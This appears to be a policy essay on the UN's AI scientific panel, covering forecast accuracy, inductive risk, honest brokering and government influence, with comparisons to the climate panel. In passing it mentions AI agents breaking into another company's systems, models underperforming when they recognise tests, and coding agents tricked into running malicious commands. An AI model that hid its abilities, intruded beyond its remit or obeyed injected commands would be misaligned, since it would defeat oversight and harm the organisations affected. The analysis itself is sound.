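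The panel also described AI's effect on elections differently in two chapters. It wrote in one of "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by AI-generated fakes. It reported in the other that some experts saw AI-enabled interference in recent elections and that others contested this. A minister who read only the first passage would not learn of the dispute.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues charged in Tech Policy Press that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. That goes too far as a description of the whole report, which includes the forecasts and the evidence gaps. The charge is fair on jobs and elections, where the panel knew of a dispute and left it out of its firmest statements. The critics asked the panel to print competing positions with the basis for each, explain how it handles minority views, and adopt calibrated language. Printing the competing positions would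 help most. Calibrated words without percentages would do little, judging by what happened in Illinois.

### Alarm and extrapolation

On 21 September 2026, the day they released their brief on the Hugging Face incident, members of the UN panel discussed how to talk about extreme risks. An AFP reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who claimed that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" by about 2030. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Maria Ressa complained that people treat the risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate",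 where experts still disagree.

Bengio's distinction is the most useful of these remarks because a writer can act on it. In the case of the incident, the claim that agents broke into another company's systems is an observation. The claim that current training methods can give agents goals of their own is an inference from this and other cases. The claim that more capable agents would escape human control altogether is an extrapolation, and a reader can reject it while accepting the other two.

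The remarks about tone are harder to use. Coxon's "could" fits a chance of 0.1% as well as one of 50%, so the natural reply is to ask him for a number and his reasons. Calling the language apocalyptic doesn't show that the danger is small, and calling the truth "nuanced", as Ressa did, doesn't help a minister judge how large the danger is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wasn't always restrained either. It wrote in that day's announcement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", without saying how confident it was.

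### How well experts have forecast AI

If experts disagree about how to extrapolate, their past forecasts should show how far to trust them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Several systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

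The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On this question the specialists scored (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters about 0.95. Across four AI tests, including the Olympiad, the specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. But four tests of AI ability in the same few years are not really independent, because misjudging how fast the field was moving would make the forecasts for all four less accurate.

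The institute's newer expert panel seems to be making the same mistake. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts have erred in the other direction too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Radiologists are still in demand. On this thin record, experts have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and at least sometimes overestimated how soon practical changes would follow.

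Long-range forecasts need even more care. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported its panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The median arrival year, assuming AGI arrives by then, was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, these figures suggest that the typical expert sees about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so summarizing the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

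The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of experts. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and that forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is due more to the wording of the question than to AI itself.

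An assessment panel should therefore give most weight to forecasts that it can soon check, and publish them with the forecasters' scores. It should report long-range forecasts as the spread of informed opinion, alongside the exact question asked, and keep them out of its findings about what AI can do. The institute's follow-up of the 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on the risk of extinction, so the minister could use the scores to decide whom to ask about the next year, but not which camp to believe about extinction. The UN panel could begin by having its forty members privately answer a dozen short-term questions this autumn and publishing the scores in May.

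## What policy-neutral can mean

Someone would have to choose the dozen questions for the UN panel's members to answer this autumn. If all twelve were about hacking, the minister would learn nothing about schools or wages from the scores, and governments would probably spend more of next year discussing hacking. The members would have influenced policy without recommending anything.

### Four meanings of neutrality

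People who call a panel policy-neutral may mean any of four things:

- No recommendations: the panel doesn't tell anyone what to do.
- No sides: it doesn't favour one government, company or political camp over another.
- No values in the methods: its members reach their findings without judging what would be good or bad for people.
- No slant in the topics: its choice of subjects doesn't make one policy look better than its rivals.

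A panel can be neutral in one of these senses without being neutral in the others. For example, a judge who is impartial between two companies can still order one of them to pay at the end of the trial. A lobby group could publish a report that makes no recommendations but cites only the studies its members like.

The clearest commitment in official mandates is to make no recommendations. The UN General Assembly wanted reports that bear on policy without prescribing it, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats that formula in its July report. The panel also calls its mandate "strictly scientific, non-political", which comes close to a promise to take no sides. Under the climate panel's principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" but may deal with facts that matter to particular policies. UN News (2026) describes the UN panel's role as "scientific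 rather than regulatory", which is true but doesn't guarantee much neutrality, since a body can advocate policies without regulating anyone.

Neither panel has promised value-free methods or unslanted topics. The UN panel would have had difficulty promising unslanted topics, because governments had already ruled out military AI as a topic. The panel also writes that its report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and deciding which are pressing requires a judgment about what matters.

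### The argument from inductive risk

Many philosophers think that nobody can keep values out of the methods completely. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The American philosopher Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Applied to a panel, it runs like this:

1. The panel accepts or rejects claims, for example that a certain AI model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.
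2. The evidence never makes such a claim certain.
3. So the panel has to decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.
5. How bad that would be is a value judgment.

If all five statements are true, the panel makes a value judgment whenever it accepts or rejects a claim, even if its members are honest and careful. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People sensibly demand much stronger evidence about the drug.

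Hardly anyone disputes that the evidence is incomplete, but in 1960 Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, disputed the link between proof and stakes. He argued that scientists can commit to science's own standard of proof and apply it whatever the practical consequences. Many sciences have a convention like this, counting a result only if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. But someone who applies the same cut-off everywhere is still trading false alarms against misses, and few ministers would want the same trade made for biological weapons as for belt buckles.

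Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and showed that the judgments begin long before scientists reach a conclusion. Her main case was dioxin, a toxic chemical fed to rats in a study published in 1978. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers three times up to 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours in the same tissue. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers than one who counts none.

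People who rate AI output face the same problem. The UN panel reports that studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Suppose the raters in such a study read 100 conversations and find six clearly harmful and six borderline. They can defend any figure from 6% to 12%. A rater who worries about suicidal teenagers will honestly report a higher figure than one who worries about taking a useful service away from lonely adults.

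In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles for values. They play an indirect role when scientists use them to decide how much evidence to require, which she considered legitimate and unavoidable. They play a direct role when scientists treat them as reasons to believe a claim, which she considered illegitimate when deciding what the evidence shows. So a panel member who cares about children may require less evidence before warning that a toy is dangerous, but may not count that concern as evidence. The distinction is sound, but readers can't apply it to a finished report unless the panel states its standard of proof, because a panel with a low standard and a panel with an agenda may issue the same warning.

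### When to declare a dangerous capability

The harm a mistake would cause sets the standard of proof. Suppose a panel has to decide whether to declare that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Let *p* be the probability that it can. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, which might deprive hospitals and laboratories of a useful tool for a year, and *M* the harm from a miss, which could include deaths.

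If the panel makes the declaration, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *pM*. It should therefore declare the capability when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Two panels can read the same studies, agree on a 30% probability that an AI system has a capability, and still disagree about whether to declare it. If one panel thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so it declares the capability. If the other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, its threshold is 50%, so it does not declare the capability.

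| How many times worse a miss is | Declare the capability above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 2⅓ times | 30% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

The two panels disagree only about how to weigh deaths against lost benefits, and neither has any special authority on that. If they published only their verdicts, the minister would think they disagreed about biology or AI.

The formula simplifies by assuming that correct decisions cause no losses and that the panel has only two choices, whereas a real government could order more tests or restrict the model for a month. But somebody has to choose a threshold, and at present the companies do. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed internal risk thresholds, which they define themselves without standard tests or outside verification.

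### Leaving the threshold to the minister

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher of probability Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject claims, and that the people who have to act should apply their own thresholds. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch could serve both.

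A UN panel has more reason than most scientists to report probabilities and let governments set their own thresholds for acting, because its reports go to every member state. A false alarm about an AI model does more harm in a country where health workers depend on the model for advice than in one with plenty of doctors. The panel can't choose a threshold that suits both governments, but it can tell both that there is a 30% probability that the model has a dangerous capability. It could also report the break-even point, (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 2⅓ when *p* is 30%. A minister should then treat the capability as real if she thinks a miss is more than 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. She may find that easier to judge than what to do about a 30% probability.

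Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply three years earlier. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that the probability is 30%, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough. The argument isn't very convincing in this general form, because people can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence.

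Douglas's examples make the rejoinder harder to dismiss, because they show that scientists make choices before they have a probability to report. Those who test an AI model decide how hard to try to get the dangerous knowledge out of it, whether to let it use other software, and whether nearly right instructions count as a success. They also decide how to interpret a low score, since some models can recognise a test and perform below their ability. Suppose one reasonable set of choices puts the probability at 10% and another puts it at 50%. At 10%, a minister should act only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, while at 50% it need only be worse. A minister who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad should therefore act in either case, and one who thinks a false alarm is worse than a miss shouldn't. Only ministers who think a miss is between one and nine times as bad need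 to know how the testers made their choices.

Jeffrey's advice works well for tested AI capabilities, provided the panel reports the full range of estimates and not just the middle. It doesn't work where nobody can defend a number. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability for a severe loss of control in its September brief.

### Hedged statements

The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists in such cases should weaken a claim they can't establish until nobody could reasonably doubt it. "This model will help terrorists" might become "this model may help terrorists", or "if the tests resemble real attempts, this model shortens the work". Betz cited the climate panel's rules on uncertainty as evidence that scientists can do this in practice.

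The method avoids the problem of inductive risk because a nearly certain claim meets almost any threshold for acceptance. If a hedged statement is 99.99% certain, a reader should reject it only if she thinks wrongly accepting it would be about ten thousand times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Scientists can be confident that she doesn't think this, even without knowing her values.

Betz is largely right about plain reports of measurements. The UN panel writes that attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, and people of all political views can accept that as an account of what happened in a study.

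Hedging is less effective at keeping a report neutral about large risks. The panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No reasonable person can deny that it may, or that it may not, but the panel printed only the first statement. A panel can hedge every sentence and still alarm or reassure its readers by choosing which sentences to print.

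Stating the conditions for an outcome is usually more informative than saying it "may" happen. The panel could write that if companies let agents act for days without human approval and monitoring doesn't improve, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face will probably become more frequent. This prediction could be wrong, so it isn't as safe as Betz would like. But the minister could check whether the conditions hold in her country, and if they do, she would have some idea of what to change.

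### The honest broker

Even a panel with perfect methods has to decide how much to say about policy. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Suppose the minister asks what to do about teenagers who confide in chatbots:

- A pure scientist publishes research on how chatbots flatter their users and leaves her to find it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how often age checks fail.
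- An issue advocate argues for one policy, perhaps a ban.
- An honest broker sets out a ban, age checks, design rules, legal liability and doing nothing, with the evidence on each.

Pielke thought all four roles were legitimate, but he objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert argues for one policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thought the right role depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path nearly settles what to do. An arbiter is enough for problems like this. Information about embryos doesn't settle a dispute about abortion, so disputes of that kind call for a broker or an open advocate.

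On chatbots and children, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI moved towards advocacy. It wrote that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful educational and health applications and would not protect adults. It then wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It therefore named only the drawbacks of one policy and only the need for another. An honest broker might have written:

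"A ban would keep minors away from chatbots that encourage self-harm, as far as companies can check ages. It would also cut minors off from tutoring and health tools, and it would leave adults exposed. Stricter testing requirements would protect adults too, but testing methods are still poor, and companies would have to pay for the tests."

Ministers on both sides can use the rewritten passage, but it is longer and no longer tells them which policy the panel thinks is better. That is a loss, because the panel's members know more than the ministers do, and the ministers might have wanted their opinion. A panel that thinks its opinion matters could publish it separately, labelled as advice, if its mandate allows.

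The honest broker also has to choose which policy options to present. Nobody can list every possible policy, and a broker who leaves out "do nothing", or lists three kinds of regulation and only one voluntary code, favours one side. Pielke preferred committees with varied views because a single expert tends to overlook options that he or she dislikes. A panel of 40 members from 37 countries should do better, provided someone asks them which options are missing.

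### Mapping policy paths

Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the climate panel's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a more ambitious model in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They doubted that politicians can settle on goals by themselves and then ask scientists for the means. A policy's side effects may give people good reason to change the goal. For example, a government that wants to replace oil with fuel from crops may reconsider when it learns how this affects food prices.

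In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, scientists first find out which goals people dispute. They work out several paths to those goals, trace the costs, risks and side effects of each, and show governments a map of these paths. If the governments revise their goals, the scientists revise the map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who didn't claim that scientists have no values, wanted them to state the values behind each path and to include paths for people who reject those values.

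The climate panel's 2014 volume on cutting emissions is an example of such a map. It collected about 900 scenarios for reducing emissions and, for one demanding target, compared how much more reaching it would cost without certain technologies. Phasing out nuclear power raised the median cost by 7%, and doing without carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide underground, raised it by 138%. A minister who dislikes nuclear power can see roughly what her preference would cost without being told to give it up. The 138% figure needs care because it comes only from the few models that could reach the target without carbon capture.

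The UN panel's July report comes closest to a policy map in a small table on open and closed AI models. The table compares four degrees of openness by how much control outsiders have and how well the developer can prevent misuse. With a proprietary model, outsiders have no control, while the developer's ability to prevent misuse is "maximum but currently insufficient". With an open-weight model, outsiders have a medium degree of control and the developer can do almost nothing about misuse. The table contains no recommendation. But calling prevention "insufficient" requires a standard, and the panel gives none, so the threshold problem returns. The panel also left out what each kind of model costs and who would pay, which many governments would want to know first.

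It will be some time before the panel can draw a full map for AI. Climate economists can model the cost of a path, though they disagree about the result, but no comparable model exists for a rule on AI agents. Even without accounting for new policies, forecasts of AI's effect on output range from almost nothing to a tenfold rise. For now, the panel could draw small maps that show the rough direction of a policy's effects, such as "this rule would probably reduce misuse and slow local developers", and mark the parts that rest on judgment. An honest broker's list of options is quicker to produce and would be enough for a thematic brief. Mapping paths makes more sense for slower-moving questions, such as whether a country should build its own data centres.

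### Testing the panel's own sentences

The July report has several sentences that sound like advice. One of the vaguest is in the executive summary: "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance." It recommends no law, supports no side and is almost impossible to deny, because governance that failed to deliver benefits or reduce risks wouldn't be good. It also obscures a choice, because governments often can't get all the benefits and the smallest possible risk together. The minister's job is to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

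The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does much better in a box on schools in Türkiye. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary pupils, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than pupils without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test of what they had learned, pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, and the guided tutor reduced this harm. A minister who wants pupils to remember their mathematics can use these findings to judge products without the panel recommending one.

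The sentence on funding is more cautious and less neutral. The panel wrote that financing from many sources, including the proposed Global Fund on AI, "may help" countries to develop AI. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026), the fund would help developing countries build AI infrastructure and skills. Such funding may well help countries that lack computers, so the claim passes Betz's test. But the fund is the only financing scheme the sentence names, and the Secretary-General, who proposed it, also proposed the panel's members to the General Assembly. Development banks, regional funds and direct aid may help as well. The panel could have listed them too, or left out the example without changing the claim.

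The clearest endorsement concerns talks between companies, governments and scientists. The panel lists AI summits, standards bodies, a network of AI safety institutes and other venues, and finds each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then writes that a "United Nations-based platform is also one promising option". It cites no source for this sentence. In its opening chapter, however, it had said that it starts from the premise that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale. A reader who doesn't share that premise has little reason to find the option promising. A neutral version could read:

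Governments could hold these talks at the UN, extend the AI summits or give the network of safety institutes a larger role. UN talks would include every member state and could have a permanent venue, but more governments would have to agree on each step. Smaller groups could decide faster but would leave out many countries that AI affects.

The neutral version loses the word "promising" but little else. It is about three times as long as the original, and it makes clear that nobody has compared how well these venues work. The panel itself says that evidence on how well governance instruments work is limited.

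Some sentences give advice and so break the rule against recommendations, whatever the panel's mandate says. The panel writes that agentic AI "demands action". It also says that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Many experts would agree, but a government that puts free speech first might not, and the panel doesn't discuss the drawbacks of such rules.

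The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more careful in September. On its web page for the brief on the Hugging Face break-in, it says it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. Even so, Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a line from the brief on why several layers of safeguards "need to be combined". This is close to Pielke's tornado example, because almost everyone wants to prevent such break-ins, so a statement about what prevents them hardly takes a side.

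The panel's suggestion that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security" has a policy implication that is easy to miss. At the UN, collective security means states acting together against a threat to peace. The evidence shows that a failure at one company can harm people in another country, but not that states should deal with it rather than the company's lawyers or insurers. The panel could have reported only the harm across borders, though diplomats might then have paid less attention.

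Careful wording is also quickly lost in news coverage. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." The UN's own news service then reported that the panel had "called" for the adaptation of safeguards, in a story carried by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Guterres had gone further in July when he presented the preliminary report, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As a political leader, he may say so, but people who hear the findings and his message at the same event will easily take both for science. The panel could prevent some of this confusion by keeping "we need" out of its press releases.

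### The precautionary principle

Guterres's advice resembles the precautionary principle, a rule for acting before the science is settled. Governments adopted the best-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

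For AI, the burden of proof can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a government would act on any probability of a dangerous capability above 10%, and the evidence puts it somewhere between 5% and 50%. Nobody can prove that the probability is above or below 10%, so the company can release the model if the burden of proof is on the regulator, but has to wait if the burden is on the company. Under the Rio version, the government could not refuse to act merely because it wasn't certain, but it would still have to ask whether the measure was worth its cost.

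A neutral panel can explain both versions and say what each would imply for a given risk. It can't adopt either as its own rule for what governments should do, because it would then be choosing on behalf of every government how to weigh misses against false alarms, or who should carry the burden of proof. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stayed within this limit in September when it declined to treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as reassurance. That is a judgment about evidence, and a minister who accepts it can still decide that the available precautions are too burdensome.

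### Which risks come first

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues wrote in Tech Policy Press that the July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They added that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they didn't question those members' integrity. Their complaint was that the panel hadn't explained how it selected and ranked its topics.

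The report's seven domains give only partial support to the complaint about emphasis:

| Domain | Rough length in pages | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | 4 | Growing capabilities, agents |
| Science, health, education, farming | 2 | Present benefits and their conditions |
| Economy | 1½ | Jobs, productivity, who gains |
| Security, systems, environment | 2½ | Hacking, control of AI systems |
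| Human rights, information, democracy | 3 | Persuasion, deepfakes, surveillance |
| Culture, autonomy, child safety | 2½ | Languages, abuse images, chatbots |
| Management and governance | 2½ | Weak testing, scattered rules, open models |

The critics exaggerate when they call the coverage of present harms "much thinner" than that of frontier systems. The two domains that deal mostly with present harms, human rights and culture, take up about five and a half pages. The two that deal mostly with frontier systems, AI science and security, take up about six and a half, and much of that describes how the technology works and the revenue it generates. Inequality also gets two sections in an earlier chapter. In the executive summary, the passage on risks covers abuse images, disinformation and deaths linked to chatbots before it turns to catastrophe.

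The distinction between frontier risks and present harms is also less clear than the critics imply. The longest box in the security domain describes what recent frontier models had already done. The makers of the Firefox browser began using such models to look for flaws, as attackers also can, and in April 2026 they fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before.

The complaint is better founded for the environment. It gets one of the six key points in the domain named after it, and the panel's main takeaway for that domain doesn't mention it. The critics may also be right that members' interests matter, but those interests don't favour only catastrophic risk. Bengio works on loss of control, while Ressa works on disinformation, which gets its own section and much of another domain.

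Tucker and colleagues also accused the panel of dwelling on the weakness of governance instead of building on existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They feared this would encourage reckless interventions like the US order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. That order came before the report, so it isn't evidence of what the report leads governments to do. The panel had also written that most of the instruments governments need already exist, and that the open question is how to apply them.

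Evidence that existing rules are weak helps people who want new ones, just as evidence that a rule works helps those who want to keep it. A panel that withheld every finding with a political effect would have almost nothing to publish. A panel is neutral enough if it would have reported the opposite finding just as prominently.

The critics' request for a stated method of choosing topics is harder to answer, because reasonable criteria give different rankings and science can't determine which criterion matters most. Sexualised deepfakes of children would come near the top if topics were ranked by the number of people already harmed. The panel cites an estimate of 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. Engineered pandemics and loss of control would come first if topics were ranked by the worst plausible outcome, although neither has yet caused a catastrophe. The environment would move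 up if the ranking depended on how much a scientific assessment could add, since nobody yet has a standard way to measure AI's full impact on it.

The panel could still publish a page in which it rates each candidate topic on these three criteria and explains how it weighed them. A minister who cares more about present victims than about possible catastrophes could then reorder the topics herself and see which ones the panel had considered and left out.

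## Independence from governments

A panel is independent of governments to the extent that they can't decide what it studies, who does the work or how its reports are worded. Governments put military AI outside the UN panel's remit, for example, so its members can't cover autonomous weapons however strong the evidence about them becomes. No panel that governments create and pay for is completely independent, and one that ignored governments would soon lose its readers, so the practical question is which decisions governments keep for themselves.

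### Seven points of influence

Governments can shape an assessment through its mandate, appointments, agenda, secretariat, money, timing and text. They have kept different powers in each of the three bodies:

| | Climate panel | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN bodies set it in 1988 | Countries at the Bletchley summit asked for the report | The General Assembly set it, for civilian AI only |
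| Appointments | Governments elect the leaders and nominate authors | The UK chose the chair, and other countries nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members, and the Assembly appoints them |
| Agenda | Governments approve the outline of each report | The chair and writers plan the contents | The members choose, but have offered to take on tasks from governments |
| Secretariat | A UN agency houses it, and individual governments pay for support teams | The UK's AI Security Institute | The UN's technology office |
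| Money | Voluntary payments, mostly from governments | The UK government | Voluntary support from three governments and a private fund |
| Timing | Governments decide | Tied to AI summits | Tied to a yearly UN meeting |
| Text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers decide | The members decide |

Governments that influence a panel's appointments may still not control its findings. Robert Watson, an outspoken atmospheric chemist, sought a second term as chair of the climate panel in 2002, a year after the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a memo whether he could be replaced. The United States backed his rival, Rajendra Pachauri, who won by 76 votes to 49. But in its next assessment, in 2007, the panel called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, up from "likely" in its 2001 assessment under Watson.

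A government can do more harm by withdrawing staff. In February 2025 NASA, the American space agency, ended the contract for the team that supported the climate panel's working group on cutting emissions. The group's American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, who was also NASA's chief scientist, then missed the meeting in Hangzhou where governments settled the outlines of the next reports. The US government had not changed any of the science, but the group had lost the people who organise its work.

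The UK government controls most of the means by which a government could influence the Safety Report. It chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, funds the work and houses the secretariat in an institute that also tests AI models. The institute's staff therefore support writers who may have to judge the institute's own results. Other countries have less say, since the writers had full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

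### How governments approve a climate summary

Governments have more power over the climate panel's text than over either AI report, though only over the summaries. Approval works like this:

1. The authors condense a volume of perhaps 2,000 pages into a draft summary of about thirty, and governments comment on it in writing.
2. Delegates from up to 195 governments then meet the lead authors for about a week. A scientist who leads the working group chairs the session and puts the draft on a screen, one sentence at a time.
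3. Any delegate may object or propose other words. The authors reply, and they can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters.
4. If the room can't agree, a smaller group of delegates and authors takes the sentence away and comes back with a new version.
5. The chair moves on when nobody objects any longer. If an objection persists, the delegates can drop the sentence or have a government's differing view recorded.
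6. After the last line, governments accept the full volume without going through its wording, and the authors correct any passage that no longer matches the summary.

The authors can therefore keep a false sentence out, but they can't keep a true one in.

Delegates used this power heavily in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the summary on cutting emissions. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, published his letter of complaint to the scientists in charge. He wrote that delegates would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable, so they cut almost 75% of his section, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Objections from one or two delegations were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. He suggested changing the document's name from "Summary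 for Policymakers" to "Summary by Policymakers".

The delegates also removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, and governments were then preparing to negotiate the Paris Agreement. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the volume, were more sympathetic to the delegates in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They argued that grouping countries by present income is a choice with political consequences, and that grouping them by emissions per person or by past emissions would have made other countries look responsible for emissions. That is a fair objection to showing only one grouping, but the delegates could have met it by showing several instead of leaving the summary without any.

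The climate panel published the chapters, which kept the material deleted from the summary. A minister who read only the summary would not have known that anything had been deleted.

An AI panel would soon face the same problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power in its executive summary, and warned there that concentrated capabilities could "enable authoritarian capture". If a single government could hold up approval, American or Chinese delegates might well ask the panel to soften one or both statements.

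Time would be less of an obstacle than the climate panel's reputation suggests. The delegates in Berlin got through about thirty pages in six days. At that pace, the UN panel's executive summary, which is just under three pages, would take little more than half a day, plus some weeks beforehand for delegates to read the draft and consult their governments.

### An argument about dates

Governments can also weaken an assessment by delaying it. Since January 2024 they have argued over when the climate panel should deliver the three main volumes of its next assessment. Most want them in time for 2028, when countries will take stock of their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and some others want a slower schedule, arguing that a rushed one would leave out research and reviewers from developing countries.

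In Lima in October 2025, the governments again failed to agree on an end date, and the authors held their first meeting that December without one. In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke cited the standoff as a sign that approval is getting harder.

The request for more time may be sincere, since small research communities struggle to review thousands of pages at short notice. A delay would also suit any government that didn't want negotiators to have new findings in 2028. If the new volumes came too late, negotiators would have to rely on the last set, published in 2021 and 2022. It is impossible to tell from the request alone which motive is behind it.

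### Whether approval makes governments own the findings

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. The climate talks in Dubai in December 2023 provide good evidence for this. Nearly 200 governments recognised there that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 43% by 2030 and by 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. Both figures came from a summary that governments had approved that March, so a delegate who disputed them would have had to explain why his government had approved them.

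But a government that has approved a summary can still reject the findings or leave the panel. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the United States said that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the climate talks "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate panel, whose summaries American delegates had helped to approve for nearly four decades.

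The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a milder form of approval for the UN panel, to "encourage political buy-in". An advisory council could have changed the report's wording, but only with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. In a council of thirty, a member who wanted to cut a sentence would have needed nineteen others to agree, whereas in Berlin one or two delegations could be enough. The council would also have had to approve the finished report, so eleven members could have blocked it and bargained for changes. Governments adopted neither this method nor the climate panel's, and the UN panel's members alone decide what they publish.

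### The bargain behind the UN panel

Governments agreed to this hands-off arrangement after a dispute. According to Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, those countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Rich countries strongly opposed any such channel. Oweke calls the proposed link "tenuous", but its opponents may have disagreed.

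Developing countries and the European Union were still stressing different aims when the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the speeches. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, asked for their full inclusion "in shaping the future of AI governance". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Both aims are reasonable, because the panel might say very little if every government could steer it, but might still reflect the outlook of the few countries where most AI researchers work even if it were free of all governments.

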